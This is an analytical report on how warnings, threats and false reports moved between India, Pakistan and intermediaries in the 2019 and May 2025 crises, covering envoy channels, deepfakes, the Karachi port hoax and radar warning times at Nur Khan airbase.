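Pakistan's foreign secretary, Tehmina Janjua, was meeting the American, British and French envoys at 5:45 pm on 27 February when she paused to read out a message she had just received from the army. According to the message, India had pointed nine missiles at Pakistan for launch at any time that day, and its navy had taken up a threatening posture. Janjua asked the envoys to report this to their capitals and to urge India not to escalate.

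The message may already have lost some information by then. A satellite or an informant near a base can report launchers on the move, but neither can show what a government has decided to do with them. The warning of a launch that day had to come from an intercepted order, a source inside the Indian system or a Pakistani officer's inference. These differ greatly in reliability, and the message as Bisaria gives it did not specify which it was. It also described a preparation that Pakistan had detected and India may have wanted to hide, whereas Reuters' sources described a threat that India had made and would have wanted Pakistan to hear.

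The naval part of the warning is better supported. The Cipher Brief describes a substantial part of India's fleet along the edge of Pakistan's territorial waters while the Indian navy was looking for a Pakistani submarine. Pakistan may have misjudged why the ships were there.

The envoys then passed the same message to Washington, London and Paris. Bajwa gave a similar warning to General Joseph Votel, the US commander for the region, according to The News. Washington therefore heard of the missiles from both its diplomats and its military, and anyone who treated these reports as separate confirmations was counting Pakistani intelligence twice. *Signaling and Catalysis in Future Nuclear Crises in South Asia* (Dalton, 2019) also concluded that the missile claims seemed to start with intelligence that Pakistan had shared with the P5. Modi's figure of 12 missiles may even come from the same report,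 passed from Pakistan's army to Washington and then to the American press before he repeated it at a rally in Gujarat. The Tribune quotes him as citing American media, but nobody has identified the official behind the figure, so this route is a guess.

Pompeo, who was in Hanoi, gives a different account. His memoir, as Dawn quotes it, mentions nuclear weapons but no conventional missiles. Neither Bisaria nor the Pakistani sources in The News describe nuclear preparations on either side. India may have had a separate report about Pakistan's weapons, or "missiles" may have been changed to "nuclear missiles" as the report passed between Islamabad, Delhi and Hanoi.

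Messages going the other way were, if anything, too reassuring. Overnight the American and British envoys in Delhi told India's foreign secretary that Pakistan was ready to calm things down, act on India's evidence about the Pulwama attack and return the pilot, and that Khan would announce all this himself. When Khan spoke, Bisaria was disappointed to hear nothing about specific action against the militants. Khan also finished speaking without mentioning the pilot, and announced the release only after being prompted. Intermediaries who want both sides to stop have a reason to make each side's offer sound better than it is.

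In another version, which Yusuf and Zeb (2026) mention in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, the US national security adviser warned Islamabad that India would carry out its plans unless Pakistan freed the pilot within a set time. They also give the version in which Pakistan took its own intelligence to the P5. The accounts therefore differ on whether India set a deadline through the Americans or Pakistan raised the alarm.

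The two governments could have relied less on intermediaries. One of the Western envoys advised Janjua to tell India directly, and later that evening a Pakistani official did tell India's acting high commissioner about the nine missiles. Around midnight Khan asked to speak to Modi. Bisaria replied that Modi was unavailable and offered to take any urgent message himself, but none came. Yusuf and Zeb write that the two sides had no notable direct interaction, which is hard to reconcile with the secure call between Doval and Munir.

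Outsiders are useful when neither government believes the other, but they have their own sympathies and are not always available. Yusuf and Zeb report that Pakistan's foreign minister could not reach Pompeo in the days before the Balakot strike, and that once contact resumed, the Americans pressed Pakistan not to retaliate. Pakistan retaliated without telling Washington. In May 2025 the United States again kept its distance at first. The route through the ambassadors was also slow. Almost six hours passed between Janjua's reading of the message and Khan's request for a call. Lewis estimates that a Pakistani Shaheen missile would reach New Delhi in about seven minutes, so this kind of diplomacy can address a threatened launch but is too slow once a missile has been fired.

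### Coercion, bluff or a call for help

Bisaria believes India's threat was real and that it worked. He calls it coercive diplomacy, and said in a later interview cited by Yusuf and Zeb that India had made clear it would escalate if Pakistan kept the pilot. Khan's speech gives this some support, because he told parliament that a missile attack had been possible the night before, and a leader making a concession would rather not publicize that he made it under threat.

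It is harder to show that the threat caused the release. The sources in The News say that Bajwa suggested freeing the pilot on the morning of 28 February, after two friendly countries had telephoned to advise de-escalation. If the envoys in Delhi promised overnight that the pilot would be returned, as Bisaria writes, the decision came before those calls. Even then, Pakistan may have acted for the reason Yusuf and Zeb favour, which is that it had shot down a jet, restored its credibility and wanted to stop while it had the advantage. Bisaria's account of India's messages to Washington and London is also too vague to establish coercion. India warned of escalation if Pakistan harmed the pilot or escalated further, and in his chapter only Pakistani officials mention missiles that night.

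India may have moved some launchers, or let a plan leak, as a bluff. Pakistani intelligence expected the attack at nine o'clock, but the fact that none came doesn't show whether India had meant to fire. The sources in The News concluded that India had understood Pakistan's warning and backed off. There would also have been no attack at that hour if India was bluffing or waiting for news of the pilot, or if the intelligence was wrong. Modi's hints fit a bluff and a real plan equally well. Business Standard's *It was a terrible night* reports that he told an interviewer in May 2019 that "many mysteries" lay buried in that night. Since Pakistan released the pilot so soon, Modi may never have had to decide whether to fire.

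A third possibility is that Pakistan raised the alarm mainly to bring in outside powers, which Dalton calls catalytic signalling. The order of events on 27 February fits this. Pakistan told three Western envoys before it told India's, and it asked the Western envoys to act. On 4 March its military media wing briefed journalists about the missiles, with what Bisaria calls "some embellishments". Scroll.in's *Pakistan’s claim about not targeting military installations is false, say defence officials* reports that Indian government sources had by then accused Pakistan of trying to create a "war psychosis". Those sources are a party to the dispute, and they did not tie the phrase to missiles.

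However, the threats are unlikely to have been entirely invented. An Indian source told Reuters that Doval had said India was ready to escalate, and Reuters' Western sources in Delhi and Washington said that American diplomats had sought an assurance that India would pull back from its threat. Bajwa reportedly ordered the preparation of conventional missiles against five Indian targets, which would not have been necessary for a diplomatic performance. The report of this order comes only from Pakistani sources, six years after the event.

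More than one of these explanations may be partly true. Most likely, India readied some missiles and told Pakistan it was prepared to escalate, Pakistan's army thought an attack quite possible, and Pakistani diplomats then used the report to get Washington's attention. No published evidence shows whether Modi would have ordered an attack, and the three missile counts are not very reliable.

### Signal or noise

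Pakistani media had announced the 27 February meeting of Pakistan's National Command Authority in advance. According to Dalton, it was the first publicly announced meeting in the body's 19 years to end without a press release. The newspaper Dawn suggested that the silence was a message to the West that time for intervention was running out. Dawn may have been right, but an Indian analyst could as easily have concluded that the members had disagreed, or that they had approved something they wished to hide.

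Yusuf and Zeb examined five crises between 2001 and 2025 and argue that most of what people call nuclear signalling in South Asia is noise, meaning words and gestures that put the other side and third parties on notice without any plan to use nuclear weapons. Their main argument is that neither country kept its weapons ready to fire, so Pakistan would have had to take several steps before it could credibly threaten to use one. They find no public evidence that it began to take those steps in any of the five crises. They also observe that the signalling has become more restrained. In May 2002 Pakistan tested three types of nuclear-capable missile within four days, whereas in 2019 it held a meeting and made one pointed remark about it.

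Yusuf served as Pakistan's national security adviser after the 2019 crisis, and the argument suits a government that wants to look responsible. It may still be right, and it fits what is publicly known. But the lack of public evidence that Pakistan moved warheads is weak support, since Pakistan would try to hide any such movement.

A larger difficulty is that the other side may not understand a message as the sender intended. If Pompeo's account is right, an Indian official took Pakistan's behaviour that night for preparation to strike. A similar danger arose on the night of the Balakot bombing, though no message was involved. Yusuf and Zeb point out that Pakistan believed the type of aircraft India used could carry nuclear weapons, and that its leaders might have mistaken the raid for an attempt at a disarming first strike. Pakistan's leaders waited for daylight to find out what India had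 hit.

People also learn to ignore threats that are often repeated. Bisaria dismissed the command authority's meeting as the usual attempt to make Pakistan's nuclear threshold look lower than it was. Modi told voters in April 2019 that India had called Pakistan's nuclear bluff, according to Arab News' *Modi says India undermined Pakistan nuclear threat* (2019). If Pakistan ever did intend to carry out a nuclear threat, its first moves might look much like those India has learned to ignore.

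### Was nuclear war close?

The Week (2023) quotes Pompeo as writing that the world does not know how close the two countries came to a nuclear conflagration, and that he did not know precisely either. By his account, an Indian counterpart woke him to say that Pakistan had begun to prepare its nuclear weapons and that India was considering its own escalation. Pompeo asked India to do nothing for the moment and called Bajwa, who denied that Pakistan was preparing its weapons and believed that India was preparing its own. American diplomats then spent a few hours persuading each side that it was mistaken about the other.

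It is not clear who made the first call. Dawn identifies the counterpart as Sushma Swaraj, India's foreign minister, and treats Pompeo's "he" as a slip. But the State Department said in March 2019 that Pompeo had also spoken to Doval, so Pompeo may have meant him.

Most other participants remember less danger. Bisaria thinks that Pompeo overstated both the risk and the American role. Yusuf and Zeb contradict Pompeo on the facts, writing that Pakistani decision-makers saw no real threat of India putting nuclear warheads on its missiles. Reuters' sources in 2019 did not suggest that the missiles were anything but conventional. Bolton's doubts carry particular weight because he could have claimed some of the credit. ThePrint dates Bolton's story to 26 February, but Reuters reported that he spoke to Doval by phone on the night of the 27th, so he was probably describing the same night as Pompeo.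 Even Bolton thought it unwise to ignore two nuclear powers readying their forces.

Pompeo's account, taken literally, describes two false alarms. It contains evidence that each country suspected the other of preparing a nuclear weapon, but not that either did so. Such suspicions would still have been dangerous, and both sides might have had reasons for them. India announced on 18 March that its nuclear submarines had moved from exercises to operational deployment, which The Cipher Brief interprets as a hint that its one ballistic missile submarine may have put to sea. Bajwa reportedly ordered the head of the SPD, which also manages Pakistan's nuclear missiles, to prepare conventional ones. The Indian journalist Shekhar Gupta, whom Dalton quotes, wrote that both countries had put all their ballistic missiles under their strategic commands.

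An Indian analyst who detected the SPD's crews at work that evening would have had good reason to suspect a nuclear alert, even if every warhead stayed in storage. No source confirms that this alarmed India, but it would explain how an Indian official could report nuclear preparations and Bajwa could deny them, with both being sincere.

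## False reports in May 2025: what spread, through whom, and how fast it was corrected

In May 2025 false reports spread in public, and some had millions of views within days, whereas the February 2019 report that India had aimed nine missiles at Pakistan passed through a few officials and ambassadors. Government analysts had reason to follow the same public channels in 2025 because true news appeared there too, including early evidence that India had lost aircraft.

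### Four counts and what they leave out

Khan, Raj and Khan (2025) collected 1,200 posts from several platforms for *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, a report by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate (CSOH), a think tank in Washington. They examined 437 posts on X. Verified accounts published 179 of these (41%), and only 73 of the 437 (17%) carried a Community Note, a correction that other users write. One of the most viral posts, an AI-generated image of Rawalpindi's stadium in ruins, had 9.6 million views and no note. The researchers took their search terms from fact-checkers' reports, so they mostly found claims that fact-checkers had already debunked. False posts that no fact-checker noticed probably carried notes even less often.

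The Indian fact-checking organisation BOOM published 101 fact-checks in May 2025, 69 of them about the conflict, according to its *Recycled Footage And AI Fueled Operation Sindoor Disinfo* (2025). (Operation Sindoor is India's name for its strikes.) Of the 101, 64% featured old or unrelated material and only 13 featured AI. These figures don't measure how many false posts there were or how many people saw them, and they depend on what BOOM chose to check. Old footage is also easier to debunk than a new claim about a battle, because a search for matching images can turn up the original.

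In August 2026 the Digital Rights Foundation (DRF), a Pakistani organisation, published *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms*, in which Khan, Khan and colleagues studied about 1,100 posts. They counted hate speech and AI-generated content as well as false reports, so the total is not a count of falsehoods. Every X post they had recorded from April and May 2025 was still online when they published. They contradict themselves about TikTok, saying in one place that most of the videos were gone and in another that most of the misogynistic ones were untouched. Their sample excludes private messages on WhatsApp and Telegram and covers few languages besides English and Urdu. Most of the posts came from Indian accounts, but that may reflect how they gathered the sample. CSOH supplied the Indian data, so the two studies are not fully independent.

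Only one of the four counts compares 2025 with 2019. Khare, Shin and Singhal (2026), in *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)*, used a language model to label 305,217 Reddit comments from ten communities. The labels cover how a comment frames the conflict, such as in terms of security or harm to civilians, and whether its tone is positive or negative. The mix of labels was almost the same after the Pulwama attack in 2019 as during Operation Sindoor in 2025. The cosine distance between the two, which is zero for identical proportions, was 0.007. The distance was 0.206 between Pulwama and India's removal of Kashmir's special constitutional status six months later.

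Reddit users argued about the two military crises in much the same way. The study can't show whether they repeated more falsehoods in 2025, because it did not check whether claims were true, and in a test its labeller found only one of 14 factual claims. It also includes just one Pakistani community, and nearly all the comments are in English.

These samples show that false reports spread widely, but none of them is random, so they cannot show what share of all posts about the crisis was false.

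### What the false reports looked like

Recycled footage was the most common kind of false report in BOOM's count. One viral video was said to show damage at Nur Khan airbase after the Indian strike. BOOM traced it to the airport at Khartoum, partly because an aircraft in it had "Sudan" written on its tail. India did hit Nur Khan, so a viewer who realised the video was false could have wrongly concluded that the strike was invented too. India's governing party, the BJP, posted a montage presented as Indian strikes that included footage of Iranian missiles hitting an Israeli airbase.

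Video-game clips came from both countries. On 8 May an official Pakistani government account posted a montage on X that included a scene from the combat game Arma III. The post had 2.4 million views, and a Community Note appeared more than 20 hours later, according to *Missiles and misinformation* (2025) by ISD, a British research organisation. ISD's analysts looked only at X and chose their examples by hand. On the Indian side, a flight-simulator clip of Pakistani jets being shot down had 2.2 million views.

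In the best-documented AI fake, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, Pakistan's chief military spokesman, appears to admit the loss of two JF-17 fighters. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, found that someone had added a synthetic voice to footage of a December 2024 press conference, where the same journalists sat in the same seats. The Times of India, The Statesman, the Free Press Journal and the channel News18 Bangla reported the admission as real, then later rewrote or removed their stories.

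Alt News ran the clip through a detection program, which scored the audio as 99% AI-generated and the visuals as 3%, so a check of the visuals alone would have missed the fake. Even for the audio, only five of seven classifiers returned a high-confidence result, according to NewsMeter's *Pakistan's General admits to losing two JF-17 fighter jets?*. DRF founder Nighat Dad thought the lip movements were nearly perfect. In an interview carried by RNZ (2025), she said that only the dialect of Urdu and some typically Indian mispronunciations had revealed the fake. Alt News, however, first became suspicious because the lips did not match the words.

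Pakistan's Express Tribune reported the same day that the clip was a deepfake, but ISD found two copies on X, with 825,000 and 365,000 views, and neither had a note.

Another crisis will probably bring more such clips. According to BOOM's *A Nuclear Rivalry Enters The Deepfake Era*, the outlet published over 30 fact-checks of synthetic media between the conflict and December 2025, and India's service chiefs were regular targets. An analyst quoted there says military leaders have become easier to fake because they have appeared in public more often since May 2025.

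Forged official notices were cruder. One claimed that all university exams in India had been cancelled. Another, which had spelling errors and no proper date or signature, announced the death in jail of Pakistan's former prime minister Imran Khan. A third, made to look like a government letter, supported the rumour of a radiation leak in Pakistan, which grew out of the reported strike at Kirana Hills. Khan and colleagues at CSOH found that several large accounts had posted this rumour in nearly identical words at around midnight on 12 May, which suggests coordination.

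Some of those who spread falsehoods were open about it. Jaipur Dialogues, an Indian outlet with more than 450,000 followers on X, told its readers, "If the news damages Pakistan — true or false — amplify it." By the outlet's own account, this was disinformation. In most other cases, researchers can show that a post was false but not that its author knew it was false.

### Karachi port, hour by hour

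On the night of 8 May, Indian television reported several events that never happened. Khandekar (2025), reporting for the American broadcaster NPR, found channels claiming that the Indian army was marching into Pakistan and that Pakistan had detained its army chief. Global Voices (2025) also describes claims that Islamabad had fallen and that rebels had taken over the city of Quetta. The false report documented in the most detail was that the Indian navy had attacked the port of Karachi.

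BOOM's *Indian News Outlets On Misreporting Spree Over Indo-Pak Conflict* describes a WhatsApp message that placed an Indian aircraft carrier at Lahore, which has no coast. A second message soon changed the location to Karachi, and within minutes the claim was on television. Geo News' *Washington Post examines disinformation in Indian media amid war with Pakistan* recounts an exchange inside one newsroom, which the Washington Post had seen. A journalist wrote that the navy might attack imminently, and a colleague replied "Karachi". A journalist at another channel said the navy and air force had confirmed the story, and India's military did not comment.

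The times for the next day come mainly from The Week's *Karachi Port Trust X account hacked* (2025) and from Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani fact-checker. They agree on when the port denied the attack and when it recovered its account, after adjusting for the half-hour difference between Indian and Pakistani time. All times in the table are in Indian time. Sharma's Free Press Journal story, *'Unacceptable Loss Of Property'* (2025), was still reporting the damage as fact that afternoon.

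| Time | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 May, about 11:00 pm | A Hindu nationalist account on X declares the whole port "in ashes" | ISD |
| Just before midnight | The newsroom exchange; the channel reports a strike within minutes | Geo News |
| 8 May, hour unknown | An editor at the Indian channel WION posts that there was no naval action at Karachi | Alt News |
| 9 May, 5:25 am | A Pakistani journalist posts a video of himself near the port | Alt News |
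| 8:39 am | The port's X account calls the reports false and says that work is normal | The Week |
| 11:43 am | The same account announces "heavy damage" from an Indian strike | The Week |
| 12:40 pm | The account says that it was hacked | The Week |
| 1:22 pm | The Free Press Journal reports the damage, and the hack as a later claim | Sharma |
| 11:18 pm | BOOM publishes a fact-check, having asked the port and journalists at Dawn | BOOM |

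Alt News puts the hack about an hour before the port's first denial, not three hours after it. The site may have mixed up time zones, since 12:40 pm in India is 7:10 am UTC.

The port denied the reported attack nearly ten hours after the viral post, and by then some Hindi newspapers had it on their front pages. The truth was available sooner. The WION editor's post is dated 8 May, and anyone in Karachi could look at the harbour, but the channels kept repeating the story.

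A false confirmation of the attack stayed up on the port's own hacked X account for 57 minutes, so even an editor who waited for an official source would have been misled. A port official told Dawn that recovery took 30 minutes (*Karachi Port remains operational*, 2025). Nobody has shown who the hackers were. Pakistan's economic affairs ministry said its X account was also hacked that day, after a post there appealed for loans (Arab News, *Pakistan says economic affairs ministry’s X account hacked amid conflict with India*, 2025).

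An Indian cabinet minister, Kiren Rijiju, also shared the Karachi story, with a photograph from a 2023 naval drill. A foreign analyst could easily have taken his post as confirmation. The navy never claimed an attack. On 11 May a vice admiral said its ships had been ready to strike targets including Karachi "at a time of our choosing".

Corrections on X were inconsistent. The "in ashes" post reached two million views in four days and never received a Community Note. A video of a plane crash in Philadelphia, which other users claimed showed Karachi, received a note within 40 minutes but still reached 2.9 million views. A photograph of an old Indian crash, posted as a newly downed Rafale, had a note within ten minutes, but the note was gone by 27 May and X gave no reason. Television was worse at correcting its errors. ABP Ananda, a channel that had used the Philadelphia footage, replaced the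 image in its online report but left the claim in place and published no correction.

Pakistani shelling killed Qari Mohammad Iqbal, a religious teacher, at Poonch in Indian-administered Kashmir on 7 May. Several Indian channels falsely called him a terrorist, and some said an Indian strike had killed him. The false reports did serious harm to his family. The local police quickly denied that he had any militant links. On 28 June, 52 days after his death, a court ordered the police to open a case against News18 and Zee News, according to Global Voices' *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars*.

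### Silence, blocking and official rebuttals

India's officials usually briefed the press in the morning, after a night of fighting, and television filled the hours in between. In the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty*, Jency Jacob, BOOM's managing editor, says he believes the strike images India released on 7 May satisfied the Indian public at first, while Pakistani accounts were already posting fake videos. By his account, false posts from Indian accounts surged a day later. Another fact-checker, Uzair Rizvi, recalls in the same publication that he had examined about 70 different false posts by the end of 7 May.

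Some official statements were also false or doubtful, so they could not settle which reports were true. Chaudhry repeated on television the claim that Indian missiles had hit Indian territory, and said that Pakistani armed drones had hovered over Delhi. Indian authorities and fact-checkers rejected the missile claim, according to Newslaundry's *Fake pilots, fake missiles, fake news* (2025). The Indian government's Press Information Bureau had listed at least 19 fact-checks by 10 May. These included a claim that a Sukhoi jet had been downed and a rumour that cash machines would close, which BOOM identified as a hoax dating back to 2017.

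After the Pahalgam attack, India also blocked about a dozen Pakistani YouTube channels, including Dawn's. During the fighting it ordered X to hide about 8,000 accounts from users in India, and X reluctantly complied. Some of the accounts belonged to Kashmiris and other Indians. A minister later told parliament that the government had blocked more than 1,400 web addresses, according to Storyboard18, an Indian trade publication.

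India did not block outlets according to whether their reports were true. It blocked The Wire, an independent news site, for about 24 hours, until the site took down an article reporting Pakistan's claim to have shot down a Rafale. India very probably did lose one. The Quint's *Operation Sindoor* points out that the television channels that had falsely reported Karachi's destruction faced no such action. Blocking Dawn also made it harder for Indians to read the newspaper whose reporters told BOOM that there was no sign of an attack.

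Pakistan, by contrast, lifted its long ban on X. An Indian outlet and a Pakistani one both said it did so to fight the information war, though the Indian outlet called this propaganda and the Pakistani one called it countering India's narrative.

### Did false reports change military decisions?

On 31 May 2025 General Anil Chauhan, then India's chief of defence staff, said that countering false narratives had taken up about 15% of the military's effort. Reports differ on what the 15% measures. Deccan Chronicle's *Fake Narratives Consumed 15% of Army's Time During Operation Sindoor* describes it as the army's "operational bandwidth", StratNews Global as operational time, and The Wire as the time of the armed forces as a whole. Deccan Chronicle does not explain how the figure was calculated. Chauhan had a reason to make the problem sound large, since he was calling for a dedicated information-warfare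 branch.

CENJOWS (2025), an Indian defence think tank, describes a digital warfare cell that worked in real time under the Integrated Defence Staff. If that cell and the press officers did most of the countering, the 15% may include very little of commanders' own time. Deccan Chronicle blames mostly Pakistan for the false narratives, but The Wire notes that many of those responsible were inside India. The 15% is evidence that false reports took up military effort, but not that anyone fired, held back or chose a different target because of one.

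Khan and colleagues at CSOH write that the false reports contributed to real-world escalation and pushed decision-makers towards rigid positions, but they name no decision that a false report changed. A Guardian article that CSOH reposted, *Disinformation spread to mainstream channels in what experts call deliberate ‘informational warfare’*, argued that the falsehoods had fuelled a rush to war. The DRF researchers state that they did not try to measure the direct effect on public opinion, and they did not measure the effect on generals either.

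A little evidence suggests that someone meant to mislead the other side. A senior Indian security official told the Washington Post that if lower-level government sources had spread false claims deliberately, it was to create confusion "because they know the enemy is watching". The official did not say whether this had worked. Global Voices later presented the conditional remark as an admission of a deliberate tactic. The Post also reported that India's state broadcaster, Prasar Bharati, had sent a journalist the false news of a coup in Pakistan. Prasar Bharati says that it investigated and that nobody sent such a message.

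The one well-described decision to widen the fighting came from political leaders before the first strikes on 7 May, and so before the wave of false reports. In a lecture in August 2026, Chauhan said that the military chiefs had planned to open with drones, loitering munitions and guided artillery shells. The prime minister wanted something "big", and the defence minister added a target at Bahawalpur that only the air force could reach, according to The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff’s porous account of Operation Sindoor* (2026). This is one general's account, given fifteen months later, and it covers only the Indian side.

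A false report is less likely to mislead a government that can check it for itself. Both governments could check the Karachi story, since Pakistan could telephone the port and India knew where its own ships were. The coup story was more dangerous because Indian officials would have needed good intelligence from inside Pakistan to rule it out, and any who believed it would have had to ask who controlled Pakistan's nuclear weapons. No published account shows that an Indian official believed it, though one who did would be unlikely to admit it.

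## Seconds of warning at Nur Khan airbase

India struck Nur Khan airbase at Rawalpindi the night after a false report of an attack on the port of Karachi. A Pakistani official later said that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile was nuclear. If he is right, that was the least time anyone had for a judgment in either crisis. The port, by comparison, took nearly ten hours to deny the false report.

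### What India hit

Nur Khan is the headquarters of the Pakistan air force's Air Mobility Command, which transports troops, equipment and senior officials. According to ThePrint's *Fresh satellite images reveal extent of damage at Nur Khan airbase*, the base houses C-130 transport aircraft, Saab 2000 Erieye radar aircraft and Pakistan's only two Il-78 tankers, which refuel other aircraft in flight.

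The night of 9–10 May was confused well before the strike (times are Pakistani). India says high-speed missiles attacked its air bases in Punjab after 1:10 am. At about 1:45, Pakistan's chief military spokesman, Lieutenant General Chaudhry, claimed that six Indian missiles had come down inside India. Ahmed (2025), in *Pakistan says India fired missiles at 3 air bases inside country*, quotes him as calling them ballistic. The Stimson Center found no evidence for the claim. It suggests Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for firing its own missiles, or may have misread signs that a real Indian attack was about to begin.

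That attack reached Nur Khan at about 2:30, in a first wave that also hit the bases at Rafiqui, Rahim Yar Khan and Sukkur. India has never confirmed which missiles it used. According to NDTV's *80 Drones, 36 Hours, Airbase Attacked*, BrahMos missiles, European SCALP missiles or both probably hit Nur Khan. The Stimson Center cites reports of a wider mix of weapons across the night's targets, including decoy drones, drones that home in on radar signals, and Israeli rocket-powered missiles.

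The visible damage at Nur Khan was small. An image taken several hours after the strike showed damage to the base but no clear damage to aircraft, according to Views From Above's *New satellite imagery*. The Washington Post's analysts found that the night's strikes had heavily damaged "a pair of mobile buildings" used by the air force, as Daily Excelsior's *Indian strikes damage Pak Army Infrastructure* reported. William Goodhind, who analyses satellite images of conflicts, said two mobile control centres were destroyed at Nur Khan, according to Lokmat Times. Damien Symon, another image analyst, called them special-purpose trucks. The Centre for Air Power Studies (2025) identifies the target as a command centre for air defence. All four are probably describing the same vehicles, but satellite images can show only a truck's size and shape, not what it was used for. If the vehicles were an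 air defence post, their loss would have shortened Pakistan's warning of any later attack.

By 23 May Pakistan had demolished the whole complex beside the trucks. Symon took this as a sign that the strike had done more harm than the earlier pictures showed, and ThePrint suggested that blast and fire had left the buildings beyond repair. But Pakistan might have cleared a lightly damaged building to put up a better one. ThePrint also reports, without giving its source or naming the base, that India destroyed at least one transport aircraft and damaged two others that night. Pakistan acknowledged the deaths of six air force members, but these reports don't break the deaths down by base.

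Some of the other pictures are useless as evidence of the Indian strike. Full Fact's *Clip of 2023 fire falsely shared as Indian missile attack* (2025) traced a video of a fire on a road near the base to December 2023. According to Janes, Afghanistan said in March 2026 that it had also struck Nur Khan, so India may not have caused damage that appears only in newer images.

### Ballistic missile, BrahMos or drone

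Pakistani officials have described the weapon in at least three ways. In the first hours, Chaudhry said that Indian jets had fired air-to-surface missiles and that all air force assets were safe, Dawn (2025) reported. He also said that Pakistan had intercepted most of the missiles.

PTI's *Pak PM Sharif recalls 2 30 am call from army chief* (2025) quotes Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif as saying on 16 May that the army chief, Asim Munir, had telephoned him at 2:30 am. Munir told him that India had just launched ballistic missiles and that one had come down at Nur Khan. In a speech in Azerbaijan later that month, reported in Business Today's *Shehbaz Sharif's big admission* (2025), Sharif said that India had used BrahMos, which is a cruise missile, and that Pakistan had planned its own attack for 4:30 that morning. A cruise missile flies under power and can turn, while a ballistic missile burns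 its fuel early and then coasts along an arc.

Rana Sanaullah, one of Sharif's advisers, also named BrahMos when he gave the figure of 30 to 45 seconds. This is weak confirmation, because the Indian press had been naming BrahMos since at least 17 May, and Sharif and Sanaullah may have relied on the same reports or the same Pakistani briefing. Debris in Pakistan suggests that India used both BrahMos and SCALP missiles, but the Stimson Center does not link any of it to Nur Khan.

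Reports of Foreign Minister Ishaq Dar's remarks in December 2025 differ on whether he added drones as a third weapon used against Nur Khan. He said that India had sent at least 80 drones in 36 hours, that Pakistan had stopped 79, and that the last one had damaged a military installation and injured people there. Rediff's *Indian Strike Damaged Nur Khan Base, Admits Pakistan's Foreign Minister* (2025) presented this as an admission about Nur Khan, and NDTV reported that drones had struck the base. In Dawn's *Dar hails Pakistan's success in May conflict with India* (2025), Dar mentions the drones and the attack on Nur Khan separately and does not say which weapon was used against the base.

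The one drone that Dar said got through probably hit somewhere other than Nur Khan. Chaudhry said on 8 May that one drone had reached a military target near Lahore that day and injured four soldiers, according to Dawn's *25 Israeli-made drones used by India in attempt to attack Pakistan*. By 9 May, before the strike on Nur Khan, Pakistani state media had also counted 77 downed drones, close to Dar's 79. Drones may still have taken part in the strike, since Kimball and Liang cite a Pakistani military spokesman who said that India had aimed both missiles and drones at the air bases.

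So the conflict is between Sharif's two versions. He may have used "ballistic" loosely, as many politicians do. But if he quoted Munir accurately, the army may have misidentified the type of missile in its first report to the prime minister. That would have been an alarming mistake, because India's land-based nuclear missiles are mainly ballistic.

### Testing the 30 to 45 seconds

In a television interview reported by NDTV, Sanaullah said Pakistan's military had only 30 to 45 seconds to analyse whether the BrahMos that India fired at Nur Khan might carry a nuclear warhead. Outlook India's *Pakistan PM's Advisor Warns Of Near-Nuclear Crisis After BrahMos Missile Strike*, which misdates the strike to 7 May, also reports his warning that a misjudgment could have led to retaliation and nuclear war. Sanaullah is a politician whose account makes India look reckless, and Pakistan has published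 no radar record to support it.

Geometry offers a partial check. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile until it is close. The greatest distance at which a radar can see it is roughly

d ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. Each term is the distance to the horizon from that height. The constant would be 3.57 without an atmosphere, but air bends radar waves slightly downwards and lets them reach a little further.

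For a radar antenna 20 metres up and a missile flying at 15 metres, the radar horizon is about 34 kilometres (4.12 × (√20 + √15)). At 950 metres a second, a little under three times the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in 36 seconds, which is within the range Sanaullah gave. The next table changes one height at a time.

| Case | Radar height | Missile height | First visible at | Time to impact at 950 m/s |
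| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radar on a mast, very low missile | 20 m | 15 m | 34 km | 36 s |
| Radar on a mast, low missile | 20 m | 100 m | 60 km | 1 min 3 s |
| Radar on a hill, very low missile | 500 m | 15 m | 108 km | 1 min 54 s |
| Airborne radar, very low missile | 8,000 m | 15 m | 384 km | 6 min 45 s |
| Radar on a mast, high missile | 20 m | 12,200 m | 473 km | 8 min 18 s |

Warning time varies by a factor of almost 14 between the top and bottom rows. The last two times are upper limits, since no warning can last longer than the flight. Nur Khan is roughly 85 kilometres from the nearest point on the Line of Control, so a missile released there would arrive after about a minute and a half. One released 200 kilometres from the base would take three and a half minutes. The table also assumes that the radar is near the target and powerful enough to detect a small missile at the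 distance given.

A warning of 30 to 45 seconds means that Pakistan first detected the missile about 29 to 43 kilometres from the base. To detect a missile flying at 15 metres from those distances, a radar antenna would have to be between 9 and 42 metres up, which is ordinary for a ground radar. Sanaullah's statement is therefore plausible, but the calculation doesn't prove that events at Nur Khan went that way. Almost any mast radar would give a similar warning time against almost any low-flying supersonic missile, so he could have got his figure from a general briefing about BrahMos.

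Several details could push the true figure up or down:

- Hills stand between the Line of Control and Rawalpindi. They would block a low radar's view, but they would also force a fast missile to fly higher than 15 metres.
- A SCALP flies below the speed of sound. At an assumed 280 metres a second, it would need two minutes to cover the same 34 kilometres, so the claim depends on the weapon having been a BrahMos.
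- An Erieye in the right place would have given minutes of warning. No published account establishes whether one was on patrol that night.
- India had spent two days attacking Pakistani radars. The Stimson Center thinks that Pakistani crews may have cut their radar emissions to avoid drones that home in on them, which would have left gaps.

Even if the missile is visible for 36 seconds, the radar crew has less time than that to think. Suppose the radar turns once every ten seconds and the crew wants three echoes before trusting a track. The third echo comes 20 to 30 seconds after the missile crosses the horizon, which leaves 6 to 16 seconds. A radar that steers its beam electronically can check the target again much sooner.

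### What radar can't tell about a warhead

A radar measures an echo's delay, which gives the target's distance, and its direction, which gives the target's bearing and perhaps height. A shift in the echo's frequency gives the target's speed towards or away from the radar. The echo's strength is a rough and unreliable guide to the target's size. With several echoes the crew can plot the target's course and estimate where it is heading, although a cruise missile can turn at any moment and make the estimate wrong.

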